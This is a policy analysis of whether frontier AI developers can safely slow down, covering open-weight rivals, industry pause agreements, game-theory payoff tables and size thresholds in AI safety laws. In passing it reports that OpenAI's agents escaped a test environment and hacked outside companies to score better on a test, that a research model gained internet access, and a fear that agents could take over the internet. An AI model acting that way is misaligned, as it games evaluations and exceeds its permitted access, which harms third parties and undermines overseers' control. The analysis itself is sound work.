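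But capital spending is a poor measure of the cost of entering the race. Much of the money pays for chips that serve customers, and Epoch AI's researchers estimate that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Meta, SpaceX and Safe Superintelligence also found the money to enter despite rising costs. High costs have kept out firms without rich backers more clearly than they have reduced the number of frontier developers.

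The open-weight field is much more crowded, and its best models are not far behind. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models were four months behind the closed frontier on average between January and May 2026. The gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since the previous October. The UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in hacking ability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

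The lag also depends on the test and the date. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that no open-weight model had come so close to the leading models before. By early December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), probably because other developers had since released stronger models.

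Kimi also did less well in everyday use. On Agent Arena, which judges models by how well they complete real users' tasks, it ranked first among open-weight models but only 13th overall (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Even a compressed copy takes up about 1.4 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer to run, so most people would still have to rent access from a company with enough chips, although they could choose between several.

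Whether open-weight developers can keep up in the long term may depend more on economics than on ability, according to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). A developer that gives away its weights has to find another way to pay for its next model.

For now, these followers limit the leading developers' market power, but they also limit how much a merger of those developers could improve safety. If the merged company stopped improving its models, and the followers could keep up their pace without a leader to learn from, anyone could download an equally capable model within a few months.

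If AI research accelerates sharply, one developer could end up far ahead even if its rivals stayed only a few months behind. In Gan's full-speed scenario, capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only three more to reach the end. A follower four months behind would be less than halfway through when the leader finished.

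## Can an agreement among the leaders hold while others stay outside?

Followers only a few months behind make a slowdown risky for the leading developers, even if all the leaders agree to it. During 2026, one leading company made a conditional offer, and six later signed an accord. But the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so it doesn't show whether the leaders would hold back while a follower caught up.

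### From an offer to a proposal

On June 4, *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, said Anthropic expected that it would slow down or temporarily pause if others at or near the frontier did too and developers had a way to verify each other's restraint. It reported that Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase that May, and warned that AI systems might become able to design their own successors before most institutions could prepare.

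Anthropic's preferences are those of a player in an assurance game, who would cooperate if the others did, but its conditions for a pause are demanding. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic could have paused alone immediately, but it argued that this would mainly change which company was in front. It also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

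The AI researcher Jeremy Howard replied that the leader could act without waiting for anyone. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on June 10, he suggested that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research but let everyone else use it. Howard thought this would keep the frontier from advancing. But the company in second place could use the model to build a better one, so it would take the lead and the frontier would keep advancing. The plan would do more to spread power than to slow the race, which may suit Howard, since he doesn't want to slow AI research.

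On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score better on a cybersecurity test, Axios reported. A week later, employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, in case the world ever needs them.

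The signatories described in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough count of the share of employees who had signed on the day the petition came out: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. SpaceX's AI business was notably absent.

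John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence both signed the petition, according to Willison. Their companies are well-funded challengers, so the signatures are some evidence against the idea that developers with little existing business will always refuse to cooperate. But signing required no sacrifice, and they might feel differently about a pause that began before their companies had caught up.

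On September 3, five state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier developers to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They said this wouldn't replace government action, but that AI was probably advancing too fast for governments to keep up.

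On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
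3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training, and that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet.

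*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that both men backed the call the same day. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea", promised that OpenAI would have them too, and welcomed federal safety standards. These measures would let outsiders see more of what OpenAI does, but wouldn't in themselves slow it down. Musk agreed only in general terms that development needed to slow.

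The three chief executives Murphy counted as supporting the call that day did not include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In January, Hassabis had said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, a much stronger condition than any Altman or Musk attached to their support.

### An accord about controls

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which SpaceX owns. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

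- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that some of these measures might eventually become law, but the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

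*Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026) describes how the accord came about, citing reports by Semafor and Politico. Mark Zuckerberg got the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president. He circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch on September 29, and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang helped gather support. The text included no penalties or timeline.

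Meta had only just reached the frontier, so it had little reason to propose a limit on speed. But Trump opposed new safety rules, and a stricter draft might have failed no matter who wrote it. Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Their reasons are unclear. Both companies already belonged to an industry group that works on AI safety, so general opposition to cooperating with rivals was probably not the reason.

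The six companies in the accord have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported on December 3. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors a month before they know what standards the controls must meet.

In Gan's model, audits like these can reduce the danger somewhat, but they don't change how much each developer stands to gain from speeding up. They could still make a later agreement on speed easier, because an auditor who already knows a company's systems would be better able to notice an undeclared training run.

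### Who belongs and who doesn't

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It is open to companies that build frontier models and can show a strong commitment to safety. Its members fund research and work out common practices for testing models.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or misuse models, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. Sharing this information could help one developer fix a flaw that another has found. But the agreement doesn't require members to disclose how fast their next models are progressing, which the others would need to know during a slowdown.

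| Company | Member of the Forum in 2025 | Signed the accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Nvidia, SpaceX | No | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Mistral, Moonshot | No | No |

The accord covers most of the companies at or near the front, including SpaceX, which no earlier effort had included. It includes no startups or foreign developers. Zuckerberg described it as something "the whole industry could come to", but a small developer that joined would have to pay for an auditor and an independent board committee without having had any say in the text.

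Critics outside these groups have mostly objected to the leaders' power rather than to being excluded. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face worried about private coordination. Howard accused Anthropic of using its best model for frontier research while planning to sabotage others who tried to do the same.

China's developers would matter most to a slowdown. According to ABC News, Amodei ranked possible agreements with rival governments by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Agreeing to test models for dangerous capabilities before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be the hardest.

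Governments have barely begun on this list. In September, the United States and China set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Trump said he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

### What the companies did next

OpenAI paused its work more visibly than any other leader. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training. On August 18, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, because a research model had gained limited internet access.

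None of these pauses broke a commitment, and OpenAI's safety policy may have required one of them. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the July breach might have crossed the policy's "critical" threshold, at which the company had promised to stop development until it had better controls. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this.

The pauses show that a leader can pause alone for a week or two when its own systems misbehave. They are weaker evidence that it would stop for months because the whole industry was moving too fast. An 11-day pause lets a follower gain at most 11 days on the leader, unless the follower is moving faster than the leader would have.

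OpenAI also kept selling during the September pause. On the day of the accord, it introduced a new personal assistant and other products designed to make AI more independent, according to Basu. Altman said the same week that OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay spared it some of the shareholder pressure that Anthropic was about to take on.

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted that it was the company's fourth model in seven weeks. Signing the accord had not made Google wait long between models, and it didn't have to, because the accord has no rule about speed. Frequent releases don't prove that a company is developing faster, though, since it can release several versions of similar technology in quick succession.

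Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. They are the same model with different safeguards, and Artificial Analysis ranked Fable first among all models. Four days earlier, METR had published an assessment that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with research.

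Anthropic was therefore speeding up, although its chief executive had asked everyone to slow down. This didn't break its June offer, which applied only if other developers verifiably slowed down, and they hadn't. It didn't break the September commitment either, which concerned evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators.

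In the same essay, Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though in June his company had wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause. He still wanted to slow down and proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But his November position gave rivals less reason to expect that Anthropic would ever stop completely.

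Amodei also acknowledged that Anthropic's "race to the top" on safety works better when Anthropic leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that leading encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as to improve their safety. He thinks this is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are far from good enough, particularly since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place.

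### How long a pause could last

The leaders might have held back more if they had agreed on a limit, but a limit would have exposed them to developers that hadn't agreed to it. Suppose developers A and B are level and stop improving their models. Developer C carries on from four months behind, the average gap that Epoch AI found for open-weight models. A and B can stop until C draws level, so

length of a safe pause = lead ÷ catch-up speed.

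C's catch-up speed is the number of months of progress it gains on the leaders each month. If C moves as fast as the leaders would at full speed, it gains one month of progress per month while they are paused, so the pause can last four months. If the leaders drop to half speed instead of stopping, C gains only half a month per month, so the slowdown can last eight months.

This doesn't give them more time for safety. In eight months at half speed, the leaders make four months of progress, so they reach each new level of capability at most four months later than they would have at full speed. They gain the same four months by stopping completely. The better choice depends on how fast C is:

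| C's speed compared with the leaders' full speed | Time gained by stopping completely | How long half speed can last | Time gained at half speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twice as fast | 2 months | 2.7 months | 1.3 months |
| The same | 4 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| Two-thirds as fast | 6 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Half as fast | 8 months | No limit | No limit |

Against a slower outsider, a long, mild slowdown gains more time than a complete stop. Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. On these numbers, he is right if the outsiders are slow. If C is two-thirds as fast as the leaders, they can gain the extra year he hoped for by slowing to half speed. If C is just as fast, they can gain at most four months, however they arrange the slowdown.

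How long the members of an agreement can safely pause depends on their lead over the closest outsider. If a developer at the front refuses to join, that lead is zero and the others cannot safely pause at all. Getting SpaceX and Meta to sign an agreement on speed would therefore matter more than getting Mistral to sign, and the accord at least shows that both are willing to sign some kind of agreement.

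The calculation treats being overtaken as the only danger. If C builds its model carelessly, the leaders may want to stay ahead so that a more careful developer has the most capable AI. A and B could also accept being overtaken rather than race, but Tan's model of preemption shows why they may not.

### Why a third firm might stay out

C could have good reason to stay outside even if it fears a disaster. Suppose that each firm that slows down saves every firm $20 billion in expected losses from a disaster, and that slowing down costs a firm $30 billion in lost business. The firms' gains and losses, in billions of dollars, would be:

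| Firms that slow down | Each firm that slows down | Each firm that does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0 |
| One | −10 | 20 |
| Two | 10 | 40 |
| Three | 30 | – |

No firm will slow down alone. A and B can slow down together, because each knows that if it quits, the other will too, leaving it with nothing instead of 10. C would get 30 by joining them, but it gets 40 by staying out and benefiting from the safety that A and B provide. The agreement holds with two members and one outsider, although the three firms' combined payoff would be higher if C joined.

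Barrett found a similar pattern in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Treaties that no outside body can enforce tend to attract many members only when they achieve little more than the countries would have achieved without them. The White House accord fits this pattern, since it attracted six companies, some of them bitter rivals, by asking for controls that careful developers would want anyway.

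This example leaves out the race. If C used the slowdown to take more than $10 billion of business from each of A and B, they would do better by leaving the agreement. An agreement among the leaders is therefore most likely to hold if outsiders are slow, far behind or selling to different customers.

A startup has even less reason to join than C does. If it had so little to lose in a disaster that each firm's slowdown was worth only $1 billion to it, it would gain $2 billion by staying out and $3 billion, minus the cost of the delay, by joining. It would therefore stay out if the delay cost it more than $1 billion, which could easily happen to a startup with no product and impatient investors.

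### Chips and borrowed progress

The leaders could make a pause last longer by slowing outsiders down. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls on advanced chips. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills on the subject (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) and thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

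If the controls halved a Chinese developer's speed, they would double the length of a complete pause. But they could also make an agreement less likely, since China has less reason to accept a speed limit from a country that is already trying to slow it down. And they have no effect on a well-funded American outsider such as Safe Superintelligence, in which Nvidia agreed to invest two months before signing the accord. The accord does not discourage its members from selling chips or renting computing power to outsiders. If members jointly refused, the outsiders would have an obvious antitrust complaint.

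Outsiders also depend on the leaders' models. Through distillation, a developer can train its own model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Willison, Anthropic later called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" while insisting that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

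If outsiders get much of their speed from copying, they will slow down when they run out of things to copy. Suppose C matches the leaders' full speed until it draws level but manages only half that speed on its own. A and B could still stop for four months before C drew level, as before, and stopping for two more months would put them only one month behind. Being overtaken would then do them much less harm than the simple calculation suggests.

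It's hard to know how much of the followers' progress comes from the leaders' work. Meta and SpaceX had enough chips and researchers to catch up without relying mainly on distillation, though every developer learns from published research and from employees who change jobs. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how close a follower can get to the leaders, but not whether a follower could go further on its own.

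The effect of an agreement also depends on which activities the leaders stop. If they stop training but keep selling access to their existing models, as OpenAI did in September, followers can still copy those models and use them to write code and run experiments. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A follower that rents the same models gets some of the same help. Cutting off access would slow followers down, but it would also hurt ordinary customers and give the leaders the kind of advantage Howard complained about.

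### Checking on members and outsiders

Each member of an agreement would have to know that the others were really slowing down. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan could help, because they would see both a company's finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for the November assessment but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. An evaluator can still read such evidence and report only a conclusion, but the other companies would then have to trust the evaluator because they couldn't check the evidence themselves.

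Training is also easier to hide than weapons. Anthropic points out that chips and data centers have many legitimate uses, whereas a missile silo has only one. A large data center is visible from above, but observers can't see whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the massive computing infrastructure behind frontier AI makes a slowdown harder to monitor or enforce. But that infrastructure also limits the number of places inspectors would have to visit. Countries have solved comparable problems, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but Anthropic notes that such inspection systems took decades to build.

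Evaluators inside A and B would learn nothing about C, which hasn't agreed to let anyone in, so the leaders would have to judge its progress from the models it releases. If C releases each model two months after finishing it, A and B have to assume it is two months further along than it looks. If C is as fast as they are and appears to be four months behind, the longest safe pause falls from four months to two. If C waits four months before each release, the leaders can't safely pause at all.

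## Should safety rules exempt small developers?

A law can bind developers that would never join an agreement, and it can make them report things their rivals can't see. But most AI safety laws apply in full only above a threshold of revenue, spending or training compute. A small developer that stays out of the agreement might therefore escape the law too.

### What the threshold measures

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it in advance because they have to obtain the chips. More compute generally makes a model more capable. A compute threshold applies to any firm that uses enough compute to train a model, even a startup with no customers. It doesn't apply to the many AI startups that only build on other companies' models. These startups aren't frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls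 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Revenue is a better measure of what a firm can afford than of what its models can do. A revenue threshold would apply to Google and Anthropic but not to Safe Superintelligence, which has raised billions of dollars but has not sold anything. A threshold based on spending could apply to all three.

Tests of a model's capabilities come closest to measuring the danger. A rule could, for example, cover any model that is good enough at hacking, whoever trained it, which might include Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. But a developer can't know the result before training, and someone has to test every plausible model to decide which to exempt. Testing is a large part of the cost that an exemption is supposed to spare small firms.

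California's Department of Technology must review the state's thresholds every year from 2027. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training if they will be covered, how simple the threshold is and whether outsiders can check it. Thresholds based on compute or revenue meet these criteria better than capability tests do, although they reveal less about the danger.

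A rule can also combine the measures, using compute to select which models to test and capability to determine whether to block them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The government could then block a model if the tests showed unacceptable danger.

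### The rules so far

California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first major American bill of this kind, in 2024. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires less of developers and exempts the smaller ones from most of its duties.

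In the table, 10²⁶ operations means a hundred trillion trillion calculations.

| Rule | Status | Compute threshold | Revenue or spending threshold | Treatment of smaller developers above the compute threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶ operations | Over $100 million to train the model | Same duties as large ones |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties | Basic disclosure and incident reports |
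| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Same as SB 53 | Basic disclosure and incident reports |
| EU AI Act | Has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025 | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | None | Same duties, with simpler ways to comply |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Bill, not law | 10²⁶ operations | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending for the heavier duties | Disclosure and incident reports |

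Under SB 53, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly report to the state on dangers from models they use internally. A smaller frontier developer has to publish only basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, but these are narrowly defined. For instance, a developer may not have to report that a model escaped its control if nobody was injured.

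SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only for large developers. A small developer that hid an incident would be breaking the law but could not be fined under it. Its safety staff would have some protection, because the law bans every frontier developer from retaliating against whistleblowers and lets employees enforce that ban in court.

New York's law is similar to California's, but its amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) gives all frontier developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Large developers also have to register and pay the costs of the office that administers the law.

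The EU's AI Act relies less on a fixed threshold. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it doesn't. The European Commission can also add models below the threshold because of their capabilities or number of users. The Act calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized firms to comply. The EU generally counts a firm as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and either at most €50 million in turnover or at most €43 million in total assets. Safe Superintelligence could qualify despite having raised billions of dollars, because it has a small staff and no sales.

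Members of Congress had put forward three major federal proposals by December 2026, and none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

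The July version of FRONTIER had three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model. Developers in the middle tier would also publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit. Developers in the top tier, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would need an independent organization to assess them continuously. That version would have overridden parts of the California and New York laws, but Trahan's later revision leaves stronger state laws in place.

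The sponsors disagree about how much size should matter. Representative Scott Franklin, who backed the July bill, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Schiff wanted the law to require independent monitors at all companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

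### A startup and a retailer

Suppose a startup that earned $50 million last year spends $150 million of its investors' money to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Its total AI spending over three years is $400 million. A retailer with $20 billion in revenue downloads a small model that someone else trained with 10²⁴ operations. It then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on its own data, using 1% as much compute as the original training. Both companies offer their models in California, New York and the EU.

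| Rule | What the startup must do | What the retailer must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, if it had become law | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, have a yearly audit and report incidents | Nothing |
| SB 53 | Publish basic facts about the model and report incidents within 15 days | Nothing |
| RAISE Act | Publish the same facts and report incidents within 72 hours | Nothing |
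| EU AI Act | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it, document it and report serious incidents | Nothing as a model developer |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Publish a report that covers the model's risks and report incidents within 72 hours | Nothing |

If a retailer fine-tunes someone else's small model, the retailer's size makes no difference, because all these rules depend first on the model. Under EU guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If Google fine-tuned the same small model, it would have duties for its own frontier models but not for this one.

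The startup's duties depend heavily on how lawmakers measure size. New York's original bill counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to the New York State Senate, so the startup would have qualified. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's revenue threshold. The startup therefore now has only the basic duties, even though its model is just as dangerous.

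A federal draft from June 2026 would have exempted the startup completely. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, and the startup earned exactly that amount.

The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) calls this gap the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, and credits the July bill with fixing it, but the fix is only partial. The bill's lowest tier has no minimum revenue, while the higher tiers set minimums for both revenue and spending. Safe Superintelligence could therefore spend $10 billion on AI without needing a safety plan or audit, as long as it sold nothing.

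### Who should pay for precautions

The best argument for exemptions is that fixed compliance costs can keep small firms out of the market. A $10 million audit would take a fifth of the revenue of a startup that brings in $50 million, and it may achieve little if the startup's model is much weaker than models already on sale. California's legislators had this in mind when they wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

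A firm's size doesn't change how much harm its model could do to others, so an audit can be just as worthwhile for a startup's model as for Google's. The startup may be unable to afford the audit, and a firm with too little money to cover the damages it could owe has less reason to pay for one voluntarily.

Small developers don't have to be the ones who pay for safety oversight. New York already charges only large developers for running its law, and government evaluators under the SAFE AI proposal would do tests that a startup might otherwise have to buy. Exempting small developers from fees therefore makes more sense than exempting them from tests. Public money wouldn't prevent delays, though. A startup that had to wait six months for approval under the MONITOR Act might run out of cash even if the review was free.

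California legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then require another law.

Firms may also stay small on purpose. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* that many French firms stopped growing just below 50 employees, the size at which certain labor rules begin. An AI developer could similarly stop training at 0.99 × 10²⁶ operations and lose almost no capability.

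Staying under a revenue threshold would be much more expensive. A developer with $490 million in revenue and 50% annual growth would have to give up $235 million in sales the next year to stay at $500 million and avoid writing a safety plan. The bigger weakness is that SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the previous calendar year's revenue, so a startup whose revenue grew from $50 million in 2027 to $5 billion in 2028 wouldn't have the main duties until 2029.

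### When training gets cheaper

Developers need less compute every year to reach the same level of capability. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continues, a model that needs *C* operations today will fit under the American threshold after about

8 × log₂(*C* ÷ 10²⁶) months.

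In eight months, another developer could match the startup's model without crossing the threshold. For a model that needs ten times the threshold today, the wait would be about 27 months. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, and by then the compute needed to match a given model would have fallen by almost four-fifths.

DeepSeek showed how much a developer can do below the thresholds. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the EU's. R1, which was built on V3 and released a month later, rivaled OpenAI's best reasoning model on several tests.

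A compute threshold can still identify the leaders, because they usually spend their efficiency gains on training even better models. But as training becomes more efficient, the threshold misses more of the models above a fixed level of danger. If 10²⁶ operations are enough to train a model that can help design a biological weapon, a few years of progress could allow a model with the same ability to be trained with compute well below the threshold.

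Cheaper chips create the opposite problem by letting more small firms cross the threshold, some with models that are by then ordinary. Lawmakers might want to raise the threshold to spare those firms and lower it to catch dangerous models, but they can't do both with a single threshold. The July version of FRONTIER let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, while the Canary Institute wants the compute threshold lowered.

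Developers can also build on someone else's model. SB 53 counts fine-tuning toward a model's total compute, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or plans to use, more than 10²⁶ operations itself. A startup could therefore download a powerful open-weight model and train it to be better at hacking without being covered. A developer that uses distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, also doesn't have to count the compute that went into the stronger model. New York's original bill covered some distilled models, but the amended law has no such provision.

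These gaps are a good reason to use compute only to decide which models to test first. Regulators could add cheap tests of a few dangerous abilities for models below the threshold, and require a full assessment only if a model scores high on them.

### Which companies supported the bills

Companies' lobbying gives clues about what they think they would gain or lose from regulation. It isn't a precise measure of their stakes, because it also reflects their beliefs.

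| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Did not endorse it, and asked that compliance with federal or EU commitments count instead |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step |
| Google | Opposed it | Left most public opposition to trade groups |
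| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it | Criticized it for regulating how developers build AI |

OpenAI and Anthropic were both leading AI developers in 2024 and had almost no other business, but they disagreed about SB 1047. Elon Musk supported the bill even though his company xAI, then a challenger, would have had to comply with it. Company size and competitive position don't explain these differences well. The founders' views on AI risk probably explain more, at least for Anthropic and Musk.

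Many startups opposed SB 1047 even though they would never spend $100 million on training a model. Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, organized a letter against the bill that more than a hundred of them signed. Many startups build on open-weight models from companies such as Meta, and critics warned that legal liability might make those companies stop publishing the models, so a rule can hurt a small firm even if it exempts that firm. Others supported the bill, including Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion.

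Large firms benefited from some of the changes lawmakers made in response to opposition. The California Assembly reports that lawmakers raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which helped mid-sized developers. They also removed a requirement for the largest developers to undergo independent audits from 2030. New York cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines apply only to large developers, and $1 million is about 0.006% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026.

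In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and of damaging startups. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and the law does exempt them from its main duties. It would be a poor way to keep startups out of the market because it places so little burden on them. It could still help Anthropic by making its large competitors keep publishing the kind of safety plan that Anthropic already publishes.

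The accusation fits Amodei's newer proposal better. He wants compulsory testing above a compute threshold, and his essay doesn't mention a revenue exemption, so a challenger could have to wait for the same tests as Anthropic. But a revenue exemption would excuse Safe Superintelligence from testing, and that company might one day have a model as capable as Anthropic's. The effect on competition would depend mostly on how long the tests took and who paid for them.

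### Campaign money in 2026

The same companies and investors also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that wants light national rules to replace state AI laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who donated personally with his wife. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress.

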